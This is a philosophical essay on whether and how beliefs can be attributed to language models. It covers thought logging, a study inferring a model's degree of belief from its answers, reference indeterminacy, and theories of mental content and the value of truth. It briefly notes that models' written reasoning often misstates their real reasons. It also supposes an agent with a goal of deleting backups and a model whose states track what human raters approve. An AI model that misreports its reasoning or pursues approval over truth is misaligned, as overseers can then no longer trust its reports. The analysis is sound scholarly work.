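Chalmers builds on Lewis's version of the project. He calls the aim *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining what an AI system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. The long-term goal is *thought logging*, a system that would record another system's most important attitudes as they arise. His own sample log follows a chess program that is 80% confident of winning if it makes a certain queen move. In the same format, a few entries for a coding agent might read:

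- Goal: the tests pass.
- Judgment (credence 0.8): if I fix the parser, the tests will pass.
- Goal: I fix the parser.
- Action: I edit the parser.

Lewis had proposed a similar format for Karl, in which each entry gives an attitude, its strength, the time and a sentence that expresses the proposition. Lewis hoped to use only belief and desire, while Chalmers would allow other attitudes, such as supposition. A fuller log would also record the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude and the agent's reasons, for instance that it decided to fix the parser because of the judgment on the second line. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that the bug is in the parser arguably also believes that the bug is in the parser or the moon is made of cheese, along with infinitely many similar propositions. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments, or only the most significant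 attitudes.

Chalmers's interpreter can use evidence beyond behaviour, including the network's structure, weights, activations and history, and relevant facts about its environment. This would matter if a giant table stored a model's reply to every possible prompt. An interpreter limited to behaviour would have to attribute the same beliefs to the table as to the model. One who could look inside would find that the model computes its replies while the table only retrieves them, and could treat the two differently.

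Existing tools produce only fragments of a log. Chalmers describes a 2024 method that uses one probe to detect people's names in a model's activations, another for countries, and a third to match names to countries. Together they yield propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only of kinds the researchers chose beforehand. A model's written reasoning looks more like a log because it consists of sentences, but it often misstates why the model gave its answer and probably leaves out important attitudes.

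### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

If a model has a degree of belief about something, its answers to different questions about it should be consistent. The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. In one case, they asked models how likely a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure was to have chronic kidney disease, whether to screen him for it, and whether to accept various bets that he had it. They hypothesised that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that he has the disease, underlies all the answers.

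They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the cases were patients from a US national health survey. The second was Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model had to judge whether a given player was one. In the third, the model read descriptions of two conditions in a social-science experiment and judged whether the first would produce the higher average response.

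The researchers asked each of nine models 16 questions about every case. Three questions were about likelihood, and the model answered one with a number, one with a point on a five-point scale and one with a choice of five ranges. The other 13 called for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these didn't specify the stakes, and the other 12 covered four levels of stakes, each framed in three ways. At one level, for example, the researchers told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test, or to consider a bet that gains 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not.

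These framings should all lead to the same choice. If the model's degree of belief is p, a bet that gains r points or loses 1 has an expected value of rp − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). When r = 2, this threshold is one third.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that the chance of a "yes" to decision j depends on z as follows, where logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)]:

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0.

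Each decision j has its own α_j and β_j, which are the same for every patient, while z varies between patients. Because β_j must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes a "yes" more likely.

Without a restriction of this kind, the test would be trivial to pass, because a single number can encode any set of answers. We could write a model's decisions about a patient as a string of ones and zeros, put "0." in front, and say that the model's belief is 0.0110100111010. Reading off the digits would reproduce every decision, even if the model had made each one at random. Requiring z to predict answers we haven't yet seen would rule out this trick, but it wouldn't be enough to make z a belief. Suppose a model reliably recommended screening for patients with middling values of z and for no one else. We could predict its choices from z, but z would hardly be its degree of belief that the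 patient was ill. The monotonicity restriction is a mathematical form of the principle of charity, because it assumes that a model that is more confident that a patient has the disease will be more willing to screen for it and bet on it.

The researchers estimated the parameters on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. For yes-or-no answers, this is the same as AUROC. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60–90% of the variance in the models' answers. Scores for weaker models were much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve,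 made no detectable difference.

A harder test was to predict kinds of choices that hadn't been used in the estimation. The researchers assumed that the model's choice depended only on how far z lay above or below the threshold implied by the instructions, by the same rule in every framing. They estimated the rule from two framings and applied it to the third, then did the same with domains, and then changed both at once. AUROC stayed close to 1 for the most capable models, but the predictions became significantly less accurate for weaker ones. This test provides the best evidence in the study that z is more than a summary of habits, because a predictor that had only learned how a model bets on Werewolf would have no basis for predicting whom the model would screen for kidney disease.

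The results also bear on the worry, raised in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, that models might only *accept* propositions. Accepting a proposition means treating it as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it, as a lawyer may do with a client's innocence. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence. Smolin and Wilder estimated the value of z at which models switched from "no" to "yes". Weaker models often required a higher value to take a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined in detail, switched close to the instructed threshold in every framing. We would expect this if the stakes changed its decision but not its belief.

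Researchers may not need all 16 questions to estimate a model's degree of belief. For the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of the other answers combined.

However, a model's degree of belief can shift while it reasons. The researchers took 30 cases from each domain, had two models write five separate lines of reasoning about each, and asked for a probability five times after each line. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from which line of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning. A model's belief about a patient therefore depends partly on the text it has just written, and prompts and assigned roles can also change it.

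### What the hidden number leaves open

The study measures the strength of a model's belief, z, but the researchers stipulated in advance that z was a degree of belief that the patient has kidney disease. If z were instead the model's degree of belief that a good doctor would *diagnose* kidney disease, the model would give the same 16 answers, and the concordance index would be the same, as long as the model expects good doctors to be right. The study was not designed to choose between these propositions.

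Even the strength of the belief depends on an assumption. We could add a constant c to logit(z) for every patient and subtract β_j · c from each α_j without changing any predicted decision. A model that gives a patient a 20% chance of disease and usually screens above 33% would make the same choices as one that gives him a 50% chance and usually screens above 67%, because the change in preference offsets the change in belief. Smolin and Wilder fix c by assuming that when a model states a probability, it states z on average. This relies on the model's own reports, which is reasonable if the model has no motive to mislead.

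### Scrambling what words refer to

Quine and Davidson saw that content would remain unsettled even if we knew which of a speaker's sentences were true, and in which circumstances, because we could assign different objects to the words without changing those facts. The standard way to show this uses a permutation, a rule that swaps objects so that each stands in for exactly one other.

Suppose a language has three names, "Paris", "Rome" and "Cairo". Let Rome be the *counterpart* of Paris, Cairo the counterpart of Rome, and Paris the counterpart of Cairo. The scrambled interpretation makes each name refer to the counterpart of the city it usually names, so "Paris" refers to Rome. It adjusts the predicates to match, so "is in Europe" means "is the counterpart of a city in Europe".

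| Sentence | What it says when scrambled | Truth value, both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Europe | Rome is the counterpart of a city in Europe | True |
| Rome is in Europe | Cairo is the counterpart of a city in Europe | True |
| Cairo is in Europe | Paris is the counterpart of a city in Europe | False |
| Paris is north of Rome | Rome is the counterpart of a city north of the one whose counterpart is Cairo | True |

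The two changes cancel out, because an object has a property exactly when its counterpart is the counterpart of something with that property. Words such as "not", "and" and "every" make no difference, because the permutation covers every object once. The changes also cancel out in hypothetical circumstances. If Paris had been in Africa, the first sentence would have been false on both interpretations.

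We can scramble an agent's desires in the same way. If someone asks an agent to plan a holiday in Europe, it may book a flight to Paris. An interpreter who uses the scrambled scheme describes the agent's beliefs and goal in terms of counterparts, but the same events would fulfil the goal, so the interpreter predicts the same booking. If belief is whatever best predicts behaviour, neither interpretation is better than the other.

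Whether the scrambled interpreter attributes the wrong beliefs depends on what propositions are, and Chalmers mentions two views. If a proposition is a structure built from concepts, a belief about Paris differs from a belief about Rome and its counterparts, so the scrambled interpreter is wrong. If a proposition is the set of possible circumstances in which it is true, the two interpreters attribute the same belief in different words. Davidson compared such cases to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where different numbers describe the same temperature.

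Scrambling doesn't threaten the claim that a model tracks truth either, since both interpretations count the same sentences as true. Rival interpretations with different truth conditions are a greater threat, such as one that counts a sentence as true when the written record supports it.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that the same problem affects thought logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to log. The contents of the log will then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

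This argument undermines the claim that a log gives the one correct list of structured propositions. Access to activations doesn't remove the difficulty, because both interpreters can accept every fact about the activations. The argument matters less for the log's practical uses. If a log attributes to an agent the goal of deleting the backups, a scrambled log will attribute a goal that the same events would fulfil, so both logs will support the same predictions about what the agent is likely to do. The scrambled log will be much harder to read, however, which would be a defect if a model trained to report its beliefs learned such a scheme.

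### The forgotten keycard

Ordinary beliefs can lack precise content. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who arrives at the office without a keycard and says it is at home. Many propositions could describe this person's belief, such as that the keycard is on the bed, in the cupboard or in a coat pocket, and there may be no deeper fact about exactly which of them the person believes.

Asking the person where they would look first would remove some of the imprecision, but the question might lead them to form a more specific belief than they had before. Similarly, if a coding agent "believes the bug is in the parser", asking it for the exact function may prompt it to work out an answer for the first time.

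The keycard case is mostly harmless, because every candidate belief predicts that the person will ask a colleague to open the door. It suggests that a thought log should be no more specific than the behaviour it explains. Recording the judgment "the keycard is in the left pocket of the grey coat" would go beyond what the facts support, even if the keycard turned out to be there.

### Lewis's appeal to natural properties

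Lewis argued that when two interpretations fit equally well, the one that assigns more *natural* contents is correct. He held that some properties are more natural than others in that they mark real similarities between things, and that the perfectly natural ones are those that physicists discover. Being in Europe is not one of these, but it is presumably more natural than being the counterpart of a city in Europe, so the ordinary interpretation is correct on his view.

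This requires Lewis to assume that the ranking of properties is a fact about the world and doesn't just reflect our vocabulary. The scrambled predicate looks artificial partly because we had to define it using "in Europe". Someone who grew up with the scrambled language could take its predicates as basic and define ours in terms of counterparts, and ours would then have the longer definitions.

He also needs our thoughts to be about reasonably natural properties. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* reports an objection from the philosophers Robert Williams and John Hawthorne that what we think about is rarely natural in the physicist's sense. It illustrates this with an example from Noam Chomsky. A cup of tea is closer to pure H₂O than the sea is, but we call the sea water and don't call the tea water. If naturalness alone decided, we would expect "water" to apply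 more readily to the tea. Chomsky concludes that what counts as water depends on human interests.

Lewis could reply that an interpretation only has to be more natural than its rivals, and that anything we ordinarily think about is more natural than its scrambled version. This seems right for scrambled reference, but it helps less with the rival interpretations that matter for language models. "Is in France" and "is in France according to the written record" are both far from the vocabulary of physics. The first is simpler, which counts in its favour, but most of what a text-only model has encountered is the written record, which counts in favour of the second.

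Hawthorne suggests how interests could give truth a special place without making content relative to each interpreter. Any agent interested in whether it will rain is also, by a trivial step of logic, interested in whether it is *true* that it will rain. The same step doesn't lead to an interest in whether forecasters accept that it will rain. All agents therefore have an interest in truth, whatever else they care about. But the step applies only to an agent that is already interested in whether it will rain, so we can't apply it to a model while we are unsure whether the model's states concern the rain or what people write about the rain.

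## The view that content is fixed by causes and functions

Facts about a model itself may determine, independently of any interpreter, whether its states are about the rain or about what people write about the rain. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this case to introduce theories on which a thought is about whatever caused it in the right way. On other theories, a state's content depends on its connections to other states, or on why evolution or learning preserved it.

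When a language model processes "Paris" in a sentence about the capital of France, its internal state might represent the city, what texts say about the city, or just the pattern in which people use the word. As with the rival interpretation functions, the choice among these determines whether a model is wrong when it repeats a common mistake about Paris.

### Mistaking a fox for a dog

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Dogs cause a certain state in Maria's brain, so the state represents dogs. One evening a distant fox causes the same state. Intuitively, Maria has mistaken the fox for a dog, but the theory implies that she is right, because a state caused by both dogs and distant foxes represents *dog or distant fox*. Every apparent mistake adds another item to what the state represents. Jerry Fodor gave this *disjunction problem* its best-known form in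 1984. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, calls it "disjunctivitis" and gives the example of a belief that there is an ice-cream in front of you, which would represent a real ice-cream, or a plastic one, or a hologram.

Suppose a language model is given a local news story about Paris, Texas, that begins "The rodeo comes to Paris on Friday". The model goes into the state it is usually in for the French capital and continues the story with a parade along the Seine. It seems to have confused the two places. But on the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so this state represents *the French capital or a town in Texas*, and the model has not confused them.

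Informational theories explain a state's content by the information it carries rather than by what causes it. Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state carries the information that p if the probability of p, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. A state can't carry false information in this sense, so Dretske took its content to be the information it carried while the creature was learning, which makes errors possible once learning ends. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of learning, and that a fox would have set off Maria's state just before learning ended. It is then unclear why she learned *dog* rather than *dog or fox*, unless we appeal to what her teacher had in mind.

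A language model's weights stop changing at a definite moment, which answers half of this objection. The other half remains, because the training text presumably included news from Paris, Texas, and some of it may have put the model into the same state. Dretske's strict condition would then fail, and the state would have no content or a disjunctive one. Looser theories require only that the state make p more probable. But the state at the end of "The city of Paris is in France" makes it more probable that Paris is in France, that most people think so and that encyclopedias contain this claim, so these theories give the state several contents.

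Another proposal is that only causes operating in normal conditions, such as good light, fix what a state means. Its defenders then have to explain why Maria's state means *dog* rather than *dog in good light*.

Fodor's own, more ingenious solution is *asymmetric dependence*. On this account, a state represents the cause on which its other causes depend, and it is in error when one of those other causes produces it. Foxes set off Maria's state only because dogs do and foxes can look like dogs. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still set it off if foxes didn't. The account also gives the right result for the rodeo, that the model did confuse the two places, because the story set off the model's state only because "Paris" usually occurs in text about the French capital.

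### From the city to the token

We also need to know how far back along a causal chain the content lies. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, call this the distality problem and use the example of a frog that snaps at flies to distinguish it from the disjunction problem. The disjunction problem is whether the frog's state means *fly* or the logically weaker *fly or pellet*, while the distality problem is whether it means *fly* or a later cause in the chain, such as *pattern of light on the retina*.

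For a text-only model, the causal chain runs from the city of Paris to the people who have dealings with it, then to what they write, then to the token and the activation. Asymmetric dependence wrongly implies that the model's Paris state represents the word "Paris" rather than the city. Suppose that only the word could put the model into that state. If the word stopped doing so, the city could no longer affect the state. But if everyone renamed the city, the word would still trigger the state in the existing model. The city's influence therefore depends on the word's influence, but not the reverse.

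A model can reach the same state by many routes, including "the French capital" and "the city with the Eiffel Tower". We could cut any one of these without cutting the others, so there is no single connection on which all the rest depend, and Fodor's theory assigns the state no content. If the word "Paris" were the only route, the theory would assign the word as the content, still not the city. The same difficulty arises for people, who see dogs by way of patterns on the retina, so it counts against the theory more than against attributing content to models.

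Dretske argued that if a creature can always learn new ways of detecting the same thing, no fixed list of nearby causes will cover them all, so the distant thing is the better candidate for what the creature's internal state represents. Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete when the creature dies, because it stops learning. A model's list is complete even earlier, when training ends, although a prompt can extend it for the length of a conversation by introducing a nickname for Paris. Since each new way of detecting Paris consists of more text, Dretske's argument makes it unlikely that the model's state represents a particular word, but doesn't rule out that it represents *whatever texts say about Paris*.

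Research on models' internals supports the first half of that conclusion. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same core features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, while language-specific parts handled only the final translation. Such a state doesn't track the use of one word in one language.

Evidence on whether a model's internal states represent a city or the texts about it is harder to find. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes that could predict where places are from the activations of Llama-2 models, so these models' internal states mirror geography to some extent. But Iwan Williams warns that a match with the world can be a by-product of a match with something else. Presumably writers mention Paris more often with Versailles than with Vladivostok. If so, a model that captured which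 places occur together in print would also contain a rough map, and the pattern in print would explain its success at predicting text more directly than the geography would.

Many current models also process images, so a photograph of the Eiffel Tower might put a model into its Paris state. That weakens the claim that models have contact only with text. It doesn't solve the distality problem, because the pixels are another link in the causal chain between the tower and the state. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to refer to the world.

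### Borrowing reference from other people

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text could never connect its words to things. They imagined a brilliant octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people on separate islands and learns which signals follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the people itself. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way to link the word to one.

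Goldstein and Levinstein answer that causal chains can be long. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model. The thing represented also need not be a cause. A barometer represents a coming storm because falling pressure produces both the reading and the storm. Williams sees a difficulty for this kind of reply, because people often use words when the things they refer to are absent. They write about coconuts when there are none nearby, and about coconuts that are past, imaginary or merely possible. The correlation between the word and the thing is therefore weak, and a theory that relies on an indirect link needs more than correlation.

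*Externalists* about reference hold that the history of a word's use links it to what it refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give an example adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. But the belief is still about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer to Peano in the same way, because it learned from words that already had a history of meaningful use.

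Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, develop an externalism for machines. In their example, an imaginary program called SmartCredit gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. A diagram of the network does not help, because the same network trained on other data could have predicted people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the program's causal history. For names, they propose that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training.

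This account gives the Paris state a single referent, the city, because the city is the main source of the information the model has stored under that name. It also explains error simply. If the stored information includes a false founding date, the model is wrong about Paris, just as Lucy is wrong about Peano.

However, a theory of reference for names doesn't determine the content of a whole belief. *Paris is in France* and *according to the written record, Paris is in France* are both about the city, so knowing that the model's "Paris" refers to Paris doesn't tell us which of these the model believes. Cappelen and Dever treat the predicative part of content separately, using functions.

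### Whether reference needs intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that externalists leave out something essential, the speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita sees a dark shape and says "A bat is stuck in the window", meaning the animal. Everyone else can see that the shape is a cricket bat, so they think she means that. What she said still seems false, because her intention, not her hearers' interpretation, settled what "bat" meant. Borrowing a name's reference also requires an intention. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, remarked that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference.

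They conclude that a model's outputs have no meaning, because models can't have the intentions that meaning requires. We read meaning into the outputs, as we might if an ant left a trail in the shape of an English sentence. Their evidence is that a model's tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units, that it encodes "bat" the same way whichever sense is intended, and that training teaches it only which tokens follow which.

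Parts of this evidence are weak. A model starts with the same vector for every "bat", but attention lets its later vectors for the word reflect context, such as "cave" in "Out of the cave flew a bat". The point about training also confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it, a mistake for which Levinstein and Herrmann criticised other sceptics.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English*, that has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text were also the same, a model trained on English* would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. They infer that the outputs aren't sensitive to meaning. An externalist can accept that and still hold that the two models refer to different things, just as a photograph of Trudy would still be of Trudy even if it matched the photograph of Judy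 exactly.

The disagreement depends largely on what an intention is. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit intention can be just a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, so a model could have one if its internal states had content. But an intention to refer to Paris already has content, so intentions can't be what first gives thoughts their content. Their argument also concerns a model's words more directly than its beliefs. Someone who recites French phonetically may mean nothing by the words but still have beliefs.

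### Content from inference

According to *conceptual role* theories, the inferences a concept supports determine its content. This is plausible for "and", since anyone who infers "A and B" from A and B separately, and infers each of them from "A and B", seems to mean *and*. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that models can acquire meanings in this way without access to the things words stand for. A model's concept of Paris would consist partly in its inferring "Ana is in France" and "Ana is not in Rome" from "Ana is in Paris".

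Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical AND gate follows the same pattern, since its output is on exactly when both inputs are on, yet the gate doesn't mean anything. The pattern amounts to *and* only if A and B already stand for propositions. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge a similar limit, because different sets of properties can stand in the same relations, as the permuted cities did. They suggest combining structure with other conditions.

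Conceptual role also can't determine whether the content is about the city or the texts. If the written record places Ana in Paris, it also places her in France and not in Rome, so each inference about the city has a counterpart about the record. Conceptual role alone is therefore compatible with several contents.

The view that inferences help fix content also has trouble explaining error. Suppose a model infers from "Ana is in Paris" that she can walk to the Colosseum. If all the model's inferences help fix content, this one is part of what it means by "Paris", so it can't be a mistake. If only some do, we need a principled way to choose them. Some models that learned a fact in the form "A is B" could not use it in the form "B is A", and it is unclear whether to say that they had our concepts and used them badly or had different concepts.

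### What training selects for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts exist today thanks to the pumping of earlier hearts. A heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains how these theories use functions to show how a representation can be wrong. Suppose rabbits evolved neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. On these theories, the neurons represent dogs because responding to dogs kept earlier rabbits alive. When a stuffed dog sets them off, they misrepresent it as a dog.

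Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is the kind of selection that creates functions. It preserves weights that reduce prediction error, much as evolution preserves traits that help animals reproduce. They don't think it matters that training changes weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random. Papineau likewise allows learning within a single lifetime to create functions, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar for food. Models suit the theory better than brains do in one respect. Fodor doubted that natural selection could shape the firing of particular neurons, but training adjusts individual weights according to their effect on error.

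A function can still be ambiguous. Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them down towards oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. They have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate the mud, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Evolution favoured indicating both, since the bacteria found the mud by following the field. Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, holds that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out content as determinate as we usually assume.

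In pre-training, the written record plays the role of the magnetic field. Suppose guidebooks have copied the wrong height for a tower in Paris from one another. A model that stores the wrong height will predict the next guidebook better than one that stores the right height. If the function of the state that stores the height is to help predict text, the state has performed its function. On this reading, its content is what texts say about the height, and the model has made no mistake.

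Tracking the world can still be a means of predicting text, as in the example of the train from Prague. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained models on sequences generated by processes with hidden states. The models never observed those states, but the geometry of their activations matched the degrees of belief that an ideal observer would have about the hidden states. Training on prediction can therefore select for states that track the causes of the data. But the causes of a guidebook's text include its author's habit of copying as well as the tower. If a model kept one state for the height of the tower and another for the height that guidebooks give, there would be a much stronger case that the first was about the tower. Without such a separation, the theory assigns both contents to the same state, as it does for the bacteria.

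Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning on human ratings gives models the causal and historical relations to the world that reference requires. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains that, on their view, a model's states must carry information about the world and must have been selected to carry it. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they also allow that some models can meet these conditions in limited domains without human ratings. But raters reward what they believe to be true. If they share a mistake about Paris, fine-tuning on their ratings favours the mistake, which suggests that the function of the model's state is to track what raters will accept.

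Papineau considers a similar case, in which evolution may have disposed people to believe, before a fight, that they won't be hurt, because the belief stops them from flinching. The belief then seems to serve its function even when it is false. Papineau replies that the normal purpose of a belief is to guide actions so that they satisfy the believer's desires, and that preventing flinching is a special purpose that can conflict with the normal one. His example is Cuthbert Coward, who wants above all to stay unhurt. The belief makes him fight, but fighting satisfies his desire only if the belief is true, so its content is still that he won't be hurt.

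If we apply this to a model, a belief that flatters the raters could have the special purpose of pleasing them and still be about Paris, but only if the model has some goal that a false belief about Paris would frustrate. If the model wants only approval, its actions succeed because the raters agree, and the belief is about them. Papineau explains what beliefs are about in terms of desires, so we can use his theory to assign a single content to a model's belief only when we know what the model wants.

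Developers also train models on tasks where success doesn't depend only on people's opinions. A coding agent, for example, may be rewarded only if its program passes a set of tests. Suppose developers trained a travel agent model this way, rewarding it only when the traveller reached the right station in Paris. If guidebooks gave the wrong street, a model relying on a state that repeated the error would go unrewarded. This training selects for getting the street right, so on a teleological theory the state would represent the city rather than the texts.

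The same model may go through all three kinds of training. Some philosophers hold that recent selection determines a trait's function. On their view, a penguin's flippers are not for flying, although its ancestors' wings were. Similarly, a state that first helped a model predict guidebooks could come to represent Paris once later training preserved it for helping travellers get there. We would then have to know a model's training history to say what it believes about Paris. Stich would insist that even this knowledge wouldn't show that truth matters more than its rivals.

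## The view that truth is one of many equally good properties

Suppose a model's training history settled what each of its internal states is about, so that we could sort the states into true and false. We could still ask why anyone should care about sorting them this way. Stich (1991) argues that most people would find no good reason to care about it even for their own beliefs. His paper, *The Fragmentation of Reason*, summarizes two chapters of his 1990 book of the same name.

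Stich came to the question through experiments by psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which seemed to show that bright people often reason badly. To help them, we have to know what makes one way of forming beliefs better than another. Stich thinks the natural answer, that the better way produces more true beliefs and fewer false ones, loses its appeal once we look closely at what truth is.

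### From brain states to TRUTH*

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Each belief is a state of someone's brain.
2. An interpretation function maps these states to propositions, and a belief is true if the function maps it to a true proposition.
3. The function we use is the one that fits our intuitions about what people believe. It depends partly on causal chains that link the parts of a belief to things in the world.
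4. Other functions map the same brain states to different propositions, and each of them defines a truth-like property of its own.
5. We have our function because of cultural and historical accident, and there is nothing special about it.
6. So most of us, on reflection, won't value true beliefs for their own sake, and we have no reason to expect them to serve our other goals better than beliefs with one of the rival properties.

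Stich's example is the belief he would express by saying "Thales drank water". Our function maps one part of this belief to Thales, an early Greek philosopher, and another part to H₂O. A second function maps the "water" part to *H₂O or XYZ*, where XYZ is an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Stich calls the belief TRUE* if this second function maps it to a true proposition. He also mentions functions that map the "Thales" part to another ancient figure. Choosing Pythagoras gives a third property, TRUTH**.

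| | Ordinary function | Function for TRUTH* | Function for TRUTH** |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thales" | Thales | Thales | Pythagoras |
| "water" | H₂O | H₂O or XYZ | H₂O |
| The belief has the property if | Thales drank H₂O | Thales drank H₂O or XYZ | Pythagoras drank H₂O |

This belief has all three properties because both men drank ordinary water. If Thales had instead drunk only XYZ all his life, the belief would be TRUE* but not true. The belief that Thales came from Miletus is true but not TRUE**, because Pythagoras came from Samos.

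These functions look contrived, but *Caring about the Truth* (Miščević, 1991) discusses a more natural alternative from Stich's book. Suppose the name "Jonah" goes back to a man who was never swallowed by a large fish, and that someone called Samues had the adventures in the biblical story. People could have used either of two rules for what a name refers to. Under one, a name refers to the person at the start of its causal chain, so the belief that Jonah was a Moabite is about the first man. Under the other, a name refers to whoever best fits the descriptions that people associate with it, so the belief is about Samues.

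Stich supports the fifth premise by pointing out that our function is untidy. The causal chain that links a child to her father's thoughts of her is very different from the one that links Socrates to our thoughts of him, and neither resembles the chains for water and quarks. According to Stich, the only thing these chains have in common is that we intuitively accept them all.

Stich asks us to imagine a Genie who offers to change the way we form beliefs, giving us either more true beliefs or more TRUE* beliefs. He expects the offer of more true beliefs to lose its special attraction once we realise that we inherited our interpretation function and never chose it. Labinaz (2016), in *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism*, quotes his remark that people who value true beliefs for their own sake make "a profoundly conservative choice", because they let tradition set their goals without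 examining it.

Stich uses the case of Harry to challenge the idea that we should prefer true beliefs because they are useful. Harry correctly believes that his plane leaves at 7:45, catches it and dies when it crashes. If he had believed that it left later, he would have missed it and lived. We can define a property that agrees with truth about everything except Harry's departure time, where the mistaken belief has the property and the correct one lacks it. Harry would have been better off with beliefs that had this property than with true ones. Stich concludes that anyone who thinks truth is the most useful property must show that it is more useful than every rival property, not just more useful than falsehood.

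### How this differs from Quine's indeterminacy

In a review of the book, also titled *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Solomon (1994) compares the argument to Quine's work on reference. Both start from the fact that we can pair the same words or mental states with things in many different ways. Quine concluded that nothing makes one pairing correct. But Stich can allow that our intuitions pick out one function, and that the belief about Thales is definitely about H₂O on that function. The same belief just as definitely has a TRUTH* condition, and Stich asks why its truth condition should matter more to us.

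Stich also needs alternatives to truth that apply to different beliefs than truth does. Loewer (1993) points out in *The Value of Truth* that one truth-like property can be more useful to have than another only if the two apply to different beliefs. Scrambling "Paris", "Rome" and "Cairo" left every sentence's truth value unchanged, so it gives us no reason to prefer one set of beliefs to another.

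Solomon objects that we can go on caring about truth even if there are several acceptable notions of it. We need only give up the idea that a single set of sentences is correct. She argues that Stich has shown only that an occasional true sentence might count as FALSE*, not that the true and the false could be swapped. This seems right about the function that adds XYZ. It is less convincing about functions that replace Thales with Pythagoras, since they affect every belief about Thales, but hardly anyone would say that those functions give acceptable notions of truth.

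### The symposium of 1991

In *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, Stich (1991) replied to four philosophers who had commented on the book in a journal symposium. One was Alvin Goldman, whose account of justification Stich had used as another example of an arbitrary notion. A belief is justified on that account if it comes from a process that would produce mostly true beliefs in "normal worlds", where our general beliefs about reality are correct. Choosing different worlds would give us a different notion, JUSTIFICATION*.

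Goldman took the argument to rest on differences between cultures, and suggested that if other cultures judge beliefs by other standards, we could add those standards to our own. Stich replied that the alternative standards exist whether or not anyone uses them, and that being able to apply a standard doesn't make us care about it. He could learn to grade beliefs by their agreement with some venerated text, for example, but he wouldn't value a high grade.

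That reply is also a problem for Stich. If we can understand a standard without caring about it, then learning that TRUTH* exists gives us no reason to care about TRUTH*. Learning this gives us a reason to care less about truth only if we had no better reason to care about truth than having inherited it.

William Lycan agreed with Stich that truth looks less interesting when compared with similar properties, but he defended it as we might defend driving on the right. A country can choose either side of the road, but everyone has to use the same one, and switching is expensive. Stich replied that a road has only two sides but there are a great many truth-like properties, so we might reach a better one by a series of small changes.

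Lycan also described a property called "gruth", which would be more adaptive than truth. He argued that natural selection could not have designed creatures whose beliefs consistently had this property, because people's lives vary too much and too unpredictably. Stich agrees about gruth, but not with Lycan's further suggestion that selection could hardly have done better than to make our methods of forming beliefs favour truth.

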